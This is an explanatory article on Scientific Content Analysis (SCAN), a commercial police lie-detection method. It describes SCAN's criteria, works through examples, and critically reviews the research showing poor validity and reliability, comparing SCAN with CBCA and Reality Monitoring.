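# Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN): how the police lie-detection method works, how it was tested and why it spread

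## What SCAN is and what a lie-detection method has to show

Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) is a commercial method for judging whether someone is lying from their written statement. Avinoam Sapir, a former polygraph examiner with the Israeli police, devised it and sells training in it through his company, the Laboratory for Scientific Interrogation (LSI), in Phoenix, Arizona. Police forces, military agencies and intelligence services in many countries, including hundreds of agencies in the United States, have taken the training. Psychologists who tested the method on statements they knew to be true or false found no evidence that it works.

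According to the American investigative newsroom ProPublica, Sapir was born in Israel in 1949, studied psychology and criminology at Bar-Ilan University, and wrote a master's thesis on interrogation in Jewish law at Tel Aviv University. ProPublica also reports that he served in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, before joining the police as a polygraph examiner. He moved to the United States in the mid-1980s and began teaching SCAN to investigators. LSI sells courses, guidebooks, software, seminar recordings and Sapir's own analyses of famous texts. ProPublica's reporters paid $2.99 for his analysis of the Mueller report.

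SCAN's basic claim is that people who tell the truth use language differently from people who lie. Sapir concluded this from his experience with polygraph examinees. *Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) Cannot Distinguish Between Truthful and Fabricated Accounts* (Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual procedure. The examinee writes down "everything that happened" in some period, without interruption. Sapir calls this statement the pure version. A trained analyst then marks up a copy, looking for about a dozen features, called criteria, that Sapir takes as signs of truth or deception, such as a missing pronoun.

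Sapir has never explained why these features should separate liars from truth tellers. The psychologist Aldert Vrij, who has studied SCAN for years, had to guess at a rationale from the criteria. In *Deception Detection* (2015), he suggests that the method at least partly assumes that liars choose their words strategically, to fit what they know while hiding their guilt.

### A verdict and a list of questions

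LSI advertises SCAN for two jobs. The Skeptic's Dictionary, a reference site on dubious claims, quotes the company's website as calling SCAN "the most effective technique available for obtaining information and detecting deception".

When analysts use SCAN to detect deception, they give a verdict on whether the writer is truthful. In 1992 a detective in Elkhart, Indiana, analysed the written answers of two suspects in a woman's disappearance and wrote a report calling one suspect "truthful" and the other "deceptive". Analysts also use SCAN to obtain information, by noting gaps or odd phrases that the interviewer then asks about.

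The verdict and the questions need different evidence. To support the verdict, researchers have to collect statements whose truth is known and count how often analysts judge them correctly. To support the questions, they have to show that interviewers who prepare with SCAN get more correct and relevant information than equally experienced interviewers who simply read the statement carefully. The analysts' accuracy matters much less here, since a mistaken suspicion can still prompt a useful question. The six published validity studies that Bogaard and colleagues found in 2016 all concern the verdict or the criteria behind it.

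LSI answers its critics by pointing to the second use. The company told ProPublica that SCAN's purpose is "not to accuse but to clear the innocent", and that every day outside investigation confirms information that analysts have found in a text. But the number of confirmations could be high even if SCAN added nothing, because it leaves out the leads that went nowhere and doesn't distinguish what a careful reader would have noticed without the method.

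In practice the two uses also overlap. In *'Language of lies'* (Nahari, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2019), Pär Anders Granhag points out that a police interviewer's opinion about a suspect's truthfulness has no value as evidence in court and is at most a starting point for further inquiry. If anything, that makes its accuracy matter more. A detective who has already decided that a suspect is lying will ask different questions from one who has not, so a wrong verdict can distort the questioning.

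### Five terms and a hundred bicycles

Suppose an insurer receives 100 written claims for bicycles reported stolen from the racks at one railway station, and some of the claimants made up the theft. A camera over the racks recorded what happened to every bicycle. An analyst who has not seen the footage reads the statements and calls each one true or false.

The footage supplies the *ground truth*: what actually happened, established independently of the method under test.

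*Reliability* is the degree to which analysts working separately reach the same findings on the same statements. Raw agreement overstates it because some agreement happens by chance. If two analysts each call 80 of the 100 claims false, they will agree on about 68 by chance (64 that both call false and 4 that both call true). Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance; 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two analysts agree on 84 claims, that is 16 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 32, so kappa is 0.5.

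*Validity* is how well a method measures what it claims to measure, which here means whether the verdicts match the footage. High reliability does not guarantee validity. Two analysts who both treat blue ink as a sign of lying will agree with each other, even though ink color doesn't show whether a claim about a bicycle is true. Poor reliability limits validity, because whenever two analysts disagree about a claim, one of them is wrong.

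The *base rate* is the share of the claims that are actually false. *Incremental value* is the accuracy the method adds to what its users would reach without it. If the insurer's ordinary clerks sort 80 of 100 claims correctly and the trained analyst sorts 84, the training has added four correct decisions per hundred claims, provided the difference is not luck.

### What "84% correct" can hide

SCAN's supporters often cite a field study of 30 police statements in which, according to Bogaard and colleagues, SCAN classified 84% correctly. That figure alone is weak evidence that SCAN can detect lies.

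An accuracy of 84% can come from the base rate alone, without any skill. If 84 of the 100 bicycle claims are false, a clerk who rejects every claim unread scores 84%. The base rate also affects how likely an accusation is to be right. Suppose the analyst recognises 84% of false claims and 84% of true ones, and judges 1,000 claims. If half of them are false, she accuses 500 people and is right about 420. If only 100 are false, she accuses 228 people and is right about 84, so nearly two thirds of the people she accuses are honest. Her overall accuracy is 84% in both cases, but in the second a clerk who accepted every claim would score 90%.

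A study of a lie-detection method also needs to test people without the training. Some batches of statements are easy for anyone to sort, because the liars contradict themselves or tell absurd stories. Without an untrained comparison group, a study can't show whether a good score reflects the analyst's skill or easy material. Two of the SCAN studies included such a group.

Doubtful ground truth does the most damage, because it can give a high score to a method that can't detect lies. Suppose there is no camera and a coin toss replaces the analyst. Of 100 claims, 50 are false, and the coin marks 25 of the false ones and 25 of the true ones as suspicious. Investigators press only those 50 claimants. Of the 25 liars, 21 confess. Of the 25 honest claimants, four are cleared when the police catch the thief. The cases of the other 25 pressed claimants stay open. A researcher who collects only the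 solved cases gets 25 statements, and the coin was right about 21 of them, or 84%.

The numbers are invented, but Bogaard and colleagues describe the same mechanism in the field evidence for SCAN. When an analyst wrongly believes a liar, investigators stop looking into that person, no evidence of the mistake turns up, and the case drops out of the sample. The confessions also depend on the method, because investigators decided whom to press partly on the basis of its verdict. If an honest claimant gave in and confessed falsely, the coin's score would go up.

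LSI gives a still higher figure on its website, saying that "the validity of SCAN reached above 95%" in a survey in an American government agency. ProPublica noted that the site neither names the agency nor links to a survey, so a reader cannot work out the base rate, the comparison group or the source of the ground truth.

### How well people do unaided

A fair test of a lie-detection method requires knowing how well people detect lies without one. The standard estimate comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which pooled results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. The judges had only a brief encounter with a stranger's speech and behaviour to go on. The paper excluded studies that trained the judges or gave them systematic aids.

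On average these people were right 54% of the time, where guessing would normally give 50%. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. The 54% therefore depends on the usual design of the experiments, in which half the messages are lies. If *p* is the share of lies and people's habits stay the same, accuracy is 0.47*p* + 0.61(1 − *p*). It would be about 60% with one lie in ten messages and about 48% with nine in ten, even though the judges' ability to tell lies from truths is the same. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data, concentrating on this bias and on the near-universal even split between truths and lies.

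Police experience does not seem to make people much better at detecting lies. In *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, Aamodt and Custer (2006) combined 108 studies and found that officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students. People's confidence in their judgments had no significant relation to their accuracy, which is a problem for any method whose reputation depends on users' reports that it works.

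The 54% is only a rough benchmark for SCAN, because a SCAN analyst works from a written statement and can reread it without a time limit. An untrained group that judges the same statements is a better comparison when a study includes one.

### Two methods with research behind them

Researchers have also built their own methods for judging statements by their content, and two of them serve as the usual comparison for SCAN.

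Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) originated in the German courts. In 1955 West Germany's supreme court required psychological assessments of credibility in virtually all contested cases of child sexual abuse, and psychologists developed lists of features to assess. In the late 1980s Günter Köhnken and Max Steller merged these into 19 criteria. An assessor checks an interview transcript for the criteria and counts each one found as a sign of truth. Most were included because they are hard to invent, such as an unexpected complication or remembered dialogue. Others were included because liars avoid them for fear of seeming suspicious, such as correcting oneself or admitting a gap in memory. SCAN analysts treat both of these as signs of deception. Absence of the criteria proves little, since a simple event or a reluctant witness can also produce an account with little detail. In court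 work CBCA is one stage of a longer procedure, in which the expert also considers other influences on the account, such as the child's age and the quality of the interview.

Reality Monitoring (RM) comes from memory research. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued that memories of real events come through the senses and so contain more sights, sounds and details of place and time, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of thinking and reasoning. Deception researchers turned this into a list of things to look for in a statement, though they have never settled on a single list. The theory fits lying imperfectly, because a liar follows a strategy rather than recalling a false memory, and often tells a mostly true story with one part changed. Gancedo, Fariña and colleagues (2021), in *Reality Monitoring*, pooled 40 studies and found that the total score separated real from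 imagined events with a *d* (the gap between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations) of 0.54. Among the single criteria, details of time separated them best, at 0.51. Emotional content did not separate them, and traces of reasoning barely did.

CBCA performs about as well. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, cite meta-analyses in which the total score had an effect size (*d*) of 0.55 for adults and 0.78 for children. Oberlader, Quinten and colleagues (2021), in *Validity of content-based techniques for credibility assessment*, reanalysed 71 studies and corrected for bias, since studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Both methods still distinguished true from invented accounts, with effects somewhere between moderate and large, but the studies varied too much for a more precise figure. The newest evidence on CBCA comes from real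 cases and other field settings. *A Meta-Analysis of Field Studies on Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (2025) included only studies that met strict standards for ground truth, and its effects for single criteria were much larger than those for most cues to deception.

Researchers usually put the accuracy of both methods at around 70%, and Vrij gives an average of 71% over 24 laboratory studies of CBCA. That is higher than a *d* of 0.55 implies. If the scores of liars and truth tellers follow bell curves of equal width and half the statements are false, the best possible cut-off at that *d* sorts only about 61% correctly; 71% would take a *d* of about 1.1. Part of the gap probably comes from how studies sort the statements. Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements*, found higher success where researchers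 used a discriminant function than where they added up the scores. A discriminant function is a formula that weights the criteria to best separate one particular set of statements, so it will usually do worse on a new set.

A detective judging a single statement also needs a cut-off fixed in advance, and these methods have no agreed one. In their part of *'Language of lies'*, Paul Taylor and two colleagues examined two interviewing techniques that also rely on truth tellers giving more detail. They calculated that a cut-off strict enough to accuse no truth teller would miss about 60% of the lies.

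## How a SCAN analysis is carried out, criterion by criterion

### From the request to the report

Investigators often ask the writer to put down "everything that happened" over a whole day, from waking up to going to bed. Vrij (2008) adds in *Detecting Lies and Deceit* that the account should have enough detail for a reader who knows nothing about the day to follow it. Investigators request these statements from both suspects and witnesses, including children.

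Sapir wants the examinee's own words, preferably handwritten by the examinee. An investigator can write down a spoken account instead, but the investigator's view of the case may then influence the wording. LSI also has a questionnaire called VIEW, which examinees fill in without an investigator present, where and when they like, and return by post or fax.

Before the writing begins, the investigator tells the examinee not to cross anything out. The examinee may add or explain things, but SCAN counts a crossed-out word as a sign of deception. Sapir also asks for handwriting because corrections don't show in typed text. An honest writer who puts "eight o'clock" and then remembers that it was nine can only leave the mistake in, add a clumsy explanation or disobey.

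The analyst marks up a copy of the finished text, which is called the pure version. Analysts circle every pronoun and also mark the text in colour. The colour key that ProPublica obtained has six colours, including yellow for "unimportant" information, such as "Brushed my teeth", and pink for missing time or missing information, such as "Later on" or "I don't remember".

Susan Adams, who taught statement analysis at the FBI Academy, describes a closely related routine in *Statement Analysis* (1996). According to a later note to the article, Sapir's work made it possible. In her routine, investigators circle the pronouns and write missing ones in the margin, underline changes of tense and vocabulary, highlight anything that doesn't answer the question, and bracket words that show a lack of conviction. Finally, they divide the statement into what happened before, during and after the event,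 and compare the lengths of the three parts.

The analyst then writes a report. According to Bogaard and colleagues, the report lists the criteria that are present but does not score them on a scale, and the analyst bases the verdict or the interview questions on it.

Sapir prefers an analyst who knows nothing about the writer or the case. He argues that outside knowledge might contaminate the analysis and that only the written statement matters. He compares the work to a Sudoku in which everything has to fit.

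This rule makes sense because an analyst who has heard that the detectives suspect the husband may see guilt in whatever he writes, and then her report only repeats their suspicion. Bogaard and colleagues also didn't tell their raters which statements were true. But some of SCAN's criteria are hard to apply without outside knowledge. The phrase "later on" may skip an hour in which nothing happened or the hour of the crime, and the analyst often can't tell which from the statement alone.

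### The twelve criteria

SCAN has no official list of criteria. The usual list is Vrij's, which contains the twelve criteria that SCAN workshops emphasise most or that researchers have used. The table gives them in his order, and the last column gives the reasons for them that Vrij, Bogaard and colleagues, and Adams report from SCAN and a related FBI method.

| Criterion | What the analyst looks for | How SCAN reads it | Reason offered |
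|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Denial of allegations | A direct denial, such as "I did not do it" | Truth | None, beyond the assumption that honest people deny directly |
| 2. Social introduction | Whether the writer introduces people by name and role, as in "my wife Lisa" | Clear introduction: truth. Missing or partial one: deception, or tension between the people | Something in the writer's mind prevented the introduction |
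| 3. Spontaneous corrections | Crossed-out words | Deception | The writer ignored the instruction |
| 4. Lack of conviction or memory | "I think", "kind of", "I can't remember" | Deception | The writer avoids commitment |
| 5. Structure of the statement | 20% before the event, 50% on the event, 30% after it | Close fit: truth. Imbalance: deception | None |
| 6. Emotions | Where in the story feelings appear | After the climax, or throughout: truth. Just before it: deception | None |
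| 7. Objective and subjective time | Whether the number of lines matches the time that passed; three or four lines per hour for an account of one day | Close match: truth. Large deviation: deception | None |
| 8. Out of sequence and extraneous information | Events out of order, or details that seem irrelevant | Deception | The writer is distracting the reader from something, or justifying an action |
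| 9. Missing information | "Later on", "finally", "shortly thereafter" | Deception, especially during the main event | The writer is skipping something |
| 10. First person singular, past tense | "I saw", rather than "I see" or "we saw" | Truth. Departures: deception | The event is over, and "I" shows commitment |
| 11. Pronouns | Missing "I" or "my"; "we" where "I" would fit | Deception | The writer avoids responsibility or denies ownership |
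| 12. Change in language | A new word for the same thing, such as "vehicle" after "car" | Deception, unless events justify the change | Something changed in the writer's mind |

Two of the criteria include numbers. Under the structure rule, a truthful ten-line statement has two lines of lead-up, five on the event and three on the aftermath. Under the time rule, an account of one day should take three or four lines for each hour. The number of words that fit on a line depends on the paper and the size of the handwriting, so the time rule can give different results for the same words.

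For most crimes, a statement can't satisfy both the time rule and the structure rule. If every hour gets the same number of lines, an event fills half the statement only if it lasts half the period covered. Suppose a woman describes a fifteen-hour day on which a man took five minutes to rob her at a bus stop. At three or four lines per hour, she should write 45 to 60 lines, with about a third of a line on the robbery. Under the structure rule, the robbery should take up 22 to 30 lines. A sensible analyst would ignore the time rule for the robbery, but she would then be choosing for herself which rule to apply.

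The recommended proportions differ between versions of the method. Adams took her balance rule from another trainer, Don Rabon, and it gives each part of the statement a third of the lines. A statement that follows this rule exactly falls 17 percentage points short of Sapir's standard for the main event. Adams allows "some degree of variation" without saying how much. As an example of too much variation, she gives a 56-line statement by a man whose house had burned down. He spent 59% of it on the time before the fire and 12.5% on the time after, and he later confessed to arson.

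The interpretation of some criteria also depends on the case. The past tense is normally a sign of truth, but Adams expects parents of a missing child to use the present tense, because they still think of the child as alive. She cites Susan Smith, the American mother who reported in 1994 that someone had abducted her children. The children were already dead, and Smith soon spoke of them in the past tense. The reasoning is plausible in that case, but it means the analyst has to know what kind of case it is before she can tell which tense is suspicious.

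Pronouns can be interpreted in more ways. If a husband keeps writing "my wife and I" instead of the shorter "we", the analyst may infer distance in the marriage. A teenager who writes "we" throughout may be hiding behind his friends. In a report of rape, Adams treats "we", as in "We went into the woods", as a departure from the norm. She says the investigator should ask whether the victim knew the attacker. If the victim denies it, Adams sees reason to believe the report is fabricated. Adams cites the experience of rape investigators for this but gives no data.

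Adams's example of lack of conviction is also a rape report. A student described waking at 3:30 a.m. to find a man holding a knife to her throat, and said that she "kind of startled". Adams considers this a gross deviation from the expected terror. But the passage is a transcript of speech, full of "you know" and "I mean", and the student says in the same sentence that she was scared. Adams mentions no confession or other evidence that the student was lying.

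### One bicycle claim, two verdicts

The hundred bicycle claims from the railway station can show how the criteria work on a whole text. Suppose the insurer asks each claimant to write down everything that happened on the day the bicycle disappeared, and one man writes:

> I left home at eight and cycled to the station with Dan, a bit late as usual. I locked my bike to the rack by the ticket hall, I think with both locks. It was starting to rain, so I put a plastic bag over the saddle. Later on I came back from work and went to the rack. The bicycle was gone. I felt sick, because my father gave it to me. I reported it to the station manager at half past six. I did not sell it.

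He had written "guard", crossed it out, and then written "station manager". Two analysts, Anna and Tom, have taken the same course and work with equal care.

Anna concludes that the claim is deceptive. The man names Dan without saying who he is, so the introduction is incomplete. She reads "I think with both locks" as a lack of conviction. He also crossed out a word after the investigator had told him not to. The plastic bag is irrelevant to the theft, so she colours it yellow. "Later on" skips the whole working day, so she colours it pink. "My bike" turns into "the bicycle", which she counts as both a change in language and a missing "my". She takes the event to be the discovery that the bicycle was gone. Two thirds of the words come before that sentence and fewer than 5% are in it, so the structure is badly unbalanced. The pace is also wrong, because he covers ten and a half hours in about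 nine lines, when it should take more than thirty. She marks the last sentence, his denial that he sold the bicycle, as extraneous because nobody had suggested that he did.

Tom concludes that the claim is truthful. He reads the last sentence as a direct denial in the first person, which SCAN counts in the writer's favour. The man says "I" throughout and tells the story in the past tense. He mentions his feelings after the discovery, where SCAN expects a truthful writer to put them. Tom takes the event to run from locking the bicycle to finding it gone, so the three parts have 19%, 52% and 29% of the words, very close to 20/50/30. He attributes the bare "Dan" to friction between the two cyclists, which the criterion allows. The jump over the working day doesn't trouble him, since the man was away from the rack. Tom decides that the signs of truth outweigh the crossing-out and the "I think".

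Both readings have a weak spot. Tom keeps the structure balanced by making the event longer, but this also puts "Later on" in the middle of the event, where a gap counts most in SCAN. Anna counts the switch from "my bike" to "the bicycle" under two criteria. Neither has broken a rule, and SCAN has no rule to settle the three points on which they differ.

The first is what makes a change of word *justified*. In his manual, Sapir tells analysts to watch words for family members, people, communication, transport and weapons, and to treat a change as deceptive unless the events justify it. Bogaard and colleagues found no explanation in the manual of what counts as a justification, so in their own study they had to score every change as a sign of deceit. Tom could defend his leniency with one of Adams's cases, in which a man wrote "my house" until he described leaving it for the last time, when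 he wrote "the house". It burned down that night. Adams found the change suspicious because it came too early. She reasoned that if he had dropped "my" because the house no longer existed, he should have done so only after learning of the fire. The bicycle owner drops "my" when he finds the rack empty, so by her reasoning the change is innocent, though Anna can reply that it was the same bicycle before and after.

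They also disagree about what is *irrelevant*. In the description that Bogaard and colleagues used, this "depends on the statement itself". Adams uses a firmer test, whether the information answers the question. But SCAN examinees are asked for everything that happened, so an honest answer can include brushing their teeth. The bicycle owner's omission of his day at the office counted as a gap, but describing that day would have counted as extraneous information.

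Vrij points out that SCAN has no total score. CBCA assessors may disagree about how many criteria a transcript meets, but they all work through the same list and base their judgment on the total. A SCAN analyst instead picks out whichever criteria seem important in the statement. Bogaard and colleagues add that it is unclear how many criteria an analyst considers and whether they all count equally. Some phrases also fit two criteria. Sapir's colour key puts "I don't remember" under missing information, while Vrij lists it under lack of memory, so an analyst who goes through the whole list could count it twice.

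Sapir's comparison with Sudoku fails here. A Sudoku has one solution, which anyone can check against the rules, but Anna and Tom can disagree without either finding an error in the other's work. Real raters have the same problem. *SCAN as an investigative tool* (Vanderhallen, Jaspaert and Vervaeke, 2015) found little agreement among them even on which criteria were present.

Anna's and Tom's analyses are much closer as sources of questions than as verdicts, and a defender of SCAN could argue that they should not be giving verdicts at all. Both analysts would probably want to ask who Dan is, whether the second lock was on, and when the man got back to the station. Those are reasonable questions, though a claims clerk with no training would probably ask about the lock too.

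### Why these features?

According to Vrij, SCAN rests on the assumption that a statement based on memory differs in content and quality from an invented one. The idea is older than SCAN. The German psychologist Udo Undeutsch published it in 1967, and Adams cites him for it. CBCA starts from the same hypothesis, which does not specify which features differ or in which direction.

CBCA's developers connected their general idea to their list of criteria with claims about what liars can't invent and what they avoid. SCAN has no such connection. Most of the reasons in the table only describe the suspicious feature in psychological terms. For example, saying that a man who leaves out "I" lacks commitment only renames the omission. It doesn't explain why a liar would leave the word out when he could easily include it.

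The lack of a theory matters most where SCAN and CBCA contradict each other, which they do on four CBCA criteria: spontaneous corrections, admitted lack of memory, events told out of order, and superfluous details. SCAN analysts treat these as signs of deception, while CBCA assessors treat them as signs of truth. In the bicycle claim, Anna counted the crossed-out "guard", the doubt about the locks and the plastic bag against the writer. A CBCA assessor who found the same features in an interview transcript would count all three in the writer's favour.

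Both interpretations of a lapse of memory may be correct, although Bogaard and colleagues say that common sense allows only one of them to be. Vrij suggests that the two methods are aimed at different kinds of lie. CBCA is aimed at liars who want to convince someone that an event took place when it didn't, and so try to sound sure and complete. SCAN is aimed at liars who only want to conceal something, for example by saying that they watched television but can't remember what was on. Admitting a lapse of memory could therefore be a sign of deception when the suspected lie is a concealment, but a sign of truthfulness when it is an invented event.

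This would justify SCAN's reading only for lies of concealment, but Sapir doesn't restrict the criteria to those. Analysts also apply them to reports of thefts and assaults that may never have happened, where the liar has to invent an event. To use Vrij's distinction, an analyst would first have to know what kind of lie she might be facing, and she often can't if she knows nothing of the case.

Research on the contested features goes against SCAN but doesn't show that they are useful for CBCA. Many of the CBCA studies that Vrij reviewed in 2008 found no difference between liars and truth tellers on the four features. Where studies did find a difference, truth tellers showed more of the features, the opposite of what SCAN predicts. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, a joint body of the FBI, the CIA and the US Defense Department, went further in its 2016 review of interrogation research,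 quoted by ProPublica, calling memory gaps and spontaneous corrections "indicators of truth, contrary to what is claimed by SCAN".

The newer averages are smaller. Vrij and colleagues report that the CBCA criteria which liars supposedly avoid for fear of looking suspicious, including corrections and admitted lapses of memory, had an average effect of only *d* = 0.13 in adults and 0.19 in children. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for CBCA's total score, a *d* of 0.13 allows only about 53% correct decisions. That figure is for a typical criterion in the group, not for corrections alone, but it suggests that a crossed-out word is very weak evidence of either honesty or lying. In the experiment by Bogaard and colleagues, corrections appeared in 56% of the true statements and 58% of the invented ones, while lapses of memory or conviction appeared in 19% of the true statements and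 16% of the invented ones.

Deception researchers have studied pronouns for longer. Bogaard and colleagues cite earlier work in which liars used fewer personal pronouns, for instance "the house" instead of "our house", which would support SCAN. But in the meta-analysis that Vrij and colleagues describe, references to oneself ("I" or "we") had no relation to lying across at least 22 tests. Such counts don't capture everything a SCAN analyst looks for in pronouns, such as the exact sentence in which "my" disappears, but they undercut the general claim that liars keep themselves out of their stories. In the statements that Bogaard and colleagues collected, 97% of the true ones and 97% of the invented ones met the pronoun criterion, so it didn't distinguish between them.

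SCAN and CBCA overlap only on emotions, and only partly. In both, feelings count as a sign of truth, and Vrij found support for this in the CBCA studies. Only SCAN also has a rule about where in the story the feelings should come.

SCAN also leaves out the details of sight, sound, place and time that CBCA and RM assessors look for, although Bogaard and colleagues cite research that found more of these details in truthful statements. SCAN analysts use the time of day mainly to judge the pacing of the story, and they may mark a small sensory detail in yellow.

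The literature on SCAN supports the method with solved cases rather than a theory. Vrij repeats several from a British Home Office study. A man reporting a stolen car wrote "Went shopping for half an hour" without an "I", and later confessed that nobody had stolen it. Another man called his car "the vehicle", "the car" and "the dark coloured car", and confessed that it did not exist. A third claimed to have fallen at work and mentioned his nervousness just before describing the fall, which is where a liar would put it according to SCAN. He confessed to insurance fraud.

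These cases show that some liars write this way, but not how often honest people do, because nobody collects true statements with the same features, such as a missing pronoun. The experiment by Bogaard and colleagues gives some idea of how common such features are. Three quarters of the true statements contained a phrase that SCAN analysts read as a sign of missing information, and more than half contained a correction. The instructions printed in the paper don't forbid crossing out, and people who are told not to cross anything out may correct themselves less. Even so, an analyst who looks for signs of deception in an honest person's statement will usually find one.

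Vrij does see some merit in the last criterion, which looks for changes of wording within one statement. It compares the writer with himself, so a man who always says "vehicle" doesn't look suspicious merely because other people say "car". It is hard to decide how large a change has to be before it means anything, and Sapir's own analyses show how he decides.

### Sapir's readings of famous texts

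Sapir has applied SCAN to many public statements. LSI's website has carried his analyses of statements by Bill Clinton, Osama bin Laden, Colin Powell and a leader of Hamas, and of North Korea's announcement of its nuclear test in 2006. Vrij noticed that Sapir gives a different set of reasons for suspecting deceit each time. Sapir also knows who made these statements and what they are about, although he warns his students against having such knowledge.

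The most detailed example is Sapir's analysis of *A Higher Loyalty*, the 2018 memoir of the former FBI director James Comey. He counted twenty uses of the verb "left" and one of "departed", and called the scene with "departed" "quite likely to be deceptive". According to a footnote, deception is likely if a writer uses the normal word three times for each use of the other word, and definite at four to one. ProPublica found no source in the footnote for these numbers. Sapir doesn't seem to follow them himself, since they would make deception definite at twenty to one.

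The rule would fail even if the numbers had a source, because it ignores how often honest writers vary their words. Suppose an honest author writes "departed" instead of "left" one time in twenty, just for variety. In 21 uses of the two verbs, there are about two chances in three that "departed" appears at least once, and when it does, the ratio of "left" to "departed" will almost always be above four to one. A 290-page book has hundreds of such pairs, so a search for rare synonyms will find "definite deception" in practically any memoir, and more of it in longer books.

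Sapir also objected that Comey calls the same machine a "laptop" in some places and a "computer" in others, and labelled this an "unjustified change of language". But a laptop is a computer, and a writer may switch between the two words to avoid repetition, which seems a good justification for the change.

Another of Sapir's rules is not among the twelve criteria. He noted fourteen passages in Comey's 290-page book that describe a door opening or closing, such as the door of a garage or a minivan, and took them as signals of possible sexual abuse in childhood. He asserts a very strong correlation between doors in an open statement and such abuse, because the abuse begins when the door opens and ends when it closes. Glynis Bogaard heard him teach the same rule at a course in Ghent in 2010. She told ProPublica that when she asked for data to support the method, he said he had them but would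 not publish them. Fourteen doors in 290 pages is about one every twenty pages, which ordinary descriptions of entering and leaving places could explain.

On a local television programme in the early 1990s, Sapir extended the criterion of denial in a similar way. Asked about rumours that he was gay or bisexual, the basketball player Magic Johnson had answered that he was not gay. Sapir reasoned that because Johnson had denied only one of the two possibilities, the other was true. But people often answer a two-part question by replying to the part they heard most clearly or that bothers them most, so a missing denial is not an admission. In the list in Vrij's book, denying an accusation counts in the writer's favour, but no rule treats a possibility as true because the speaker failed to mention it.

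Sapir used SCAN to analyse the Mueller report, the special counsel's 2019 account of Russian interference in the 2016 American election. The first page says that the FBI had opened an investigation into "whether" people in the Trump campaign were coordinating with the Russian government. Because the text has "whether" and not "whether or not", Sapir inferred that the FBI was already concentrating on only one option. But "or not" would add nothing to the meaning of that sentence, and a careful editor would cut it. Sapir was also inferring what the FBI thought in 2016 from a phrase that the special counsel's office wrote almost three years later.

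## Whether two analysts reach the same findings

LSI's website calls SCAN "a consistent formula which gives consistent results", which Verschuere (2024), in *Lie Detection*, quotes as an example of an exaggerated claim. To test for consistency, two trained analysts could read the same statements separately and a third person could compare their findings. This would be easy because nobody has to know whether the statements are true, which is usually the hard part of an accuracy study. A trainer could run the test on his own students in an afternoon.

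The result matters because an accuracy figure describes a method, rather than the analyst using it, only if it is about the same whoever applies the method. Suppose Anna and Tom, who reached opposite verdicts on one bicycle claim, judge all hundred claims, and the footage shows that Anna was correct on 85 and Tom on 55. Their average of 70% describes neither of them, and if the insurer hires Tom, his verdicts will be only slightly more accurate than coin tosses.

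Disagreement also limits how high their average accuracy can be. If Anna and Tom agree on 70 claims and disagree on 30, exactly one of them is right about each of the 30. Even if both are right about the other 70, only 170 of their 200 verdicts are correct, or 85%. If they agree on only 50 claims, their average can't be higher than 75%.

### Agreement by luck

The studies of SCAN mostly measured agreement on one criterion at a time, such as whether both raters found missing information in the same statement. Some of the criteria are present in nearly every statement, so two raters can agree on them very often by chance.

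Suppose Anna and Tom each mark missing information in 90 of the 100 claims, and they agree on 82 claims. That sounds impressive. But if each had scattered 90 marks at random, they would on average both have marked 81 claims (0.9 × 0.9) and both have left one unmarked (0.1 × 0.1), which also makes 82. That leaves no agreement beyond chance, so Cohen's kappa is zero:

kappa = (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0

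So their marks are no evidence that they were responding to the same thing in the text. If each had marked a feature in only half of the claims, chance would have produced 50 matches, and the same 82 matches would give a kappa of 0.64.

Kappa becomes unstable when a feature is almost always present. In the 2016 experiment by Bogaard and colleagues, 114 of the 117 true statements met the pronoun criterion. When two raters each find three exceptions among 117 statements, kappa is 1 if they pick the same three, 0.66 if they share two and 0.32 if they share one. If they share none, kappa is just below zero, although they still agree on 95% of the statements. Because of this problem, the researchers reported plain percentages as well as kappa.

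Consistency is a looser standard than agreement. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients*, define interrater reliability as agreement, consistency or shared variance among raters who assess the same subjects. If Tom always finds two fewer signs of deception than Anna, they disagree but rank the claims in the same order, and an insurer who knew about Tom's leniency could correct for it. But this only works if the method produces a score, and SCAN doesn't.

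### Eighty-two cases from the Dutch police

Several police regions in the Netherlands tried SCAN, and their experiences were "overwhelmingly positive", according to *Catching liars by listening carefully* (2017), a doctoral thesis at Maastricht University. But users' satisfaction is little evidence of reliability, because a detective who sees only one analysis of each statement cannot tell whether a second analyst would have marked it differently.

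In *SCAN is largely driven by 12 criteria* (2014), Bogaard and four colleagues studied how the Dutch police had used SCAN in 82 sexual abuse cases. Two coders independently recorded which criteria appeared in the written statements of victims, suspects and witnesses. They also examined the recommendations for further investigation from the SCAN analyses.

Twelve criteria accounted for most of what the analysts found. Verschuere counts 29 in SCAN, so the analyses in these cases relied on a fairly small part of it. The twelve largely overlap with the list in Vrij's book, so researchers who test that list are testing something close to what police analysts used, at least in Dutch sexual abuse cases.

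The two coders had low agreement on most of the criteria. When they looked for the same signs in the same statement, they often didn't find the same ones. They were researchers identifying criteria, so the result doesn't show how often two police analysts would have reached opposite verdicts, which come later in the process.

This is easy to understand because the criteria are vague. The descriptions that Bogaard and colleagues later printed, for example, give no threshold for an "obvious" change of vocabulary or for "large deviations" in pace.

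Low kappa scores probably reflect real disagreement on most of SCAN's criteria. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every statement meets a criterion, as in the pronoun example, where raters who agree on 95% of the statements can still score zero. But in the students' statements from the 2016 experiment, the criteria for structure, pace, corrections and missing information were each present in 56% to 75% of statements. At those rates, raters would agree by chance on only about 51% to 63% of statements, so a low kappa would reflect real disagreement. Police statements may have different rates, but most of the twelve criteria are unlikely to be almost always present or almost always absent.

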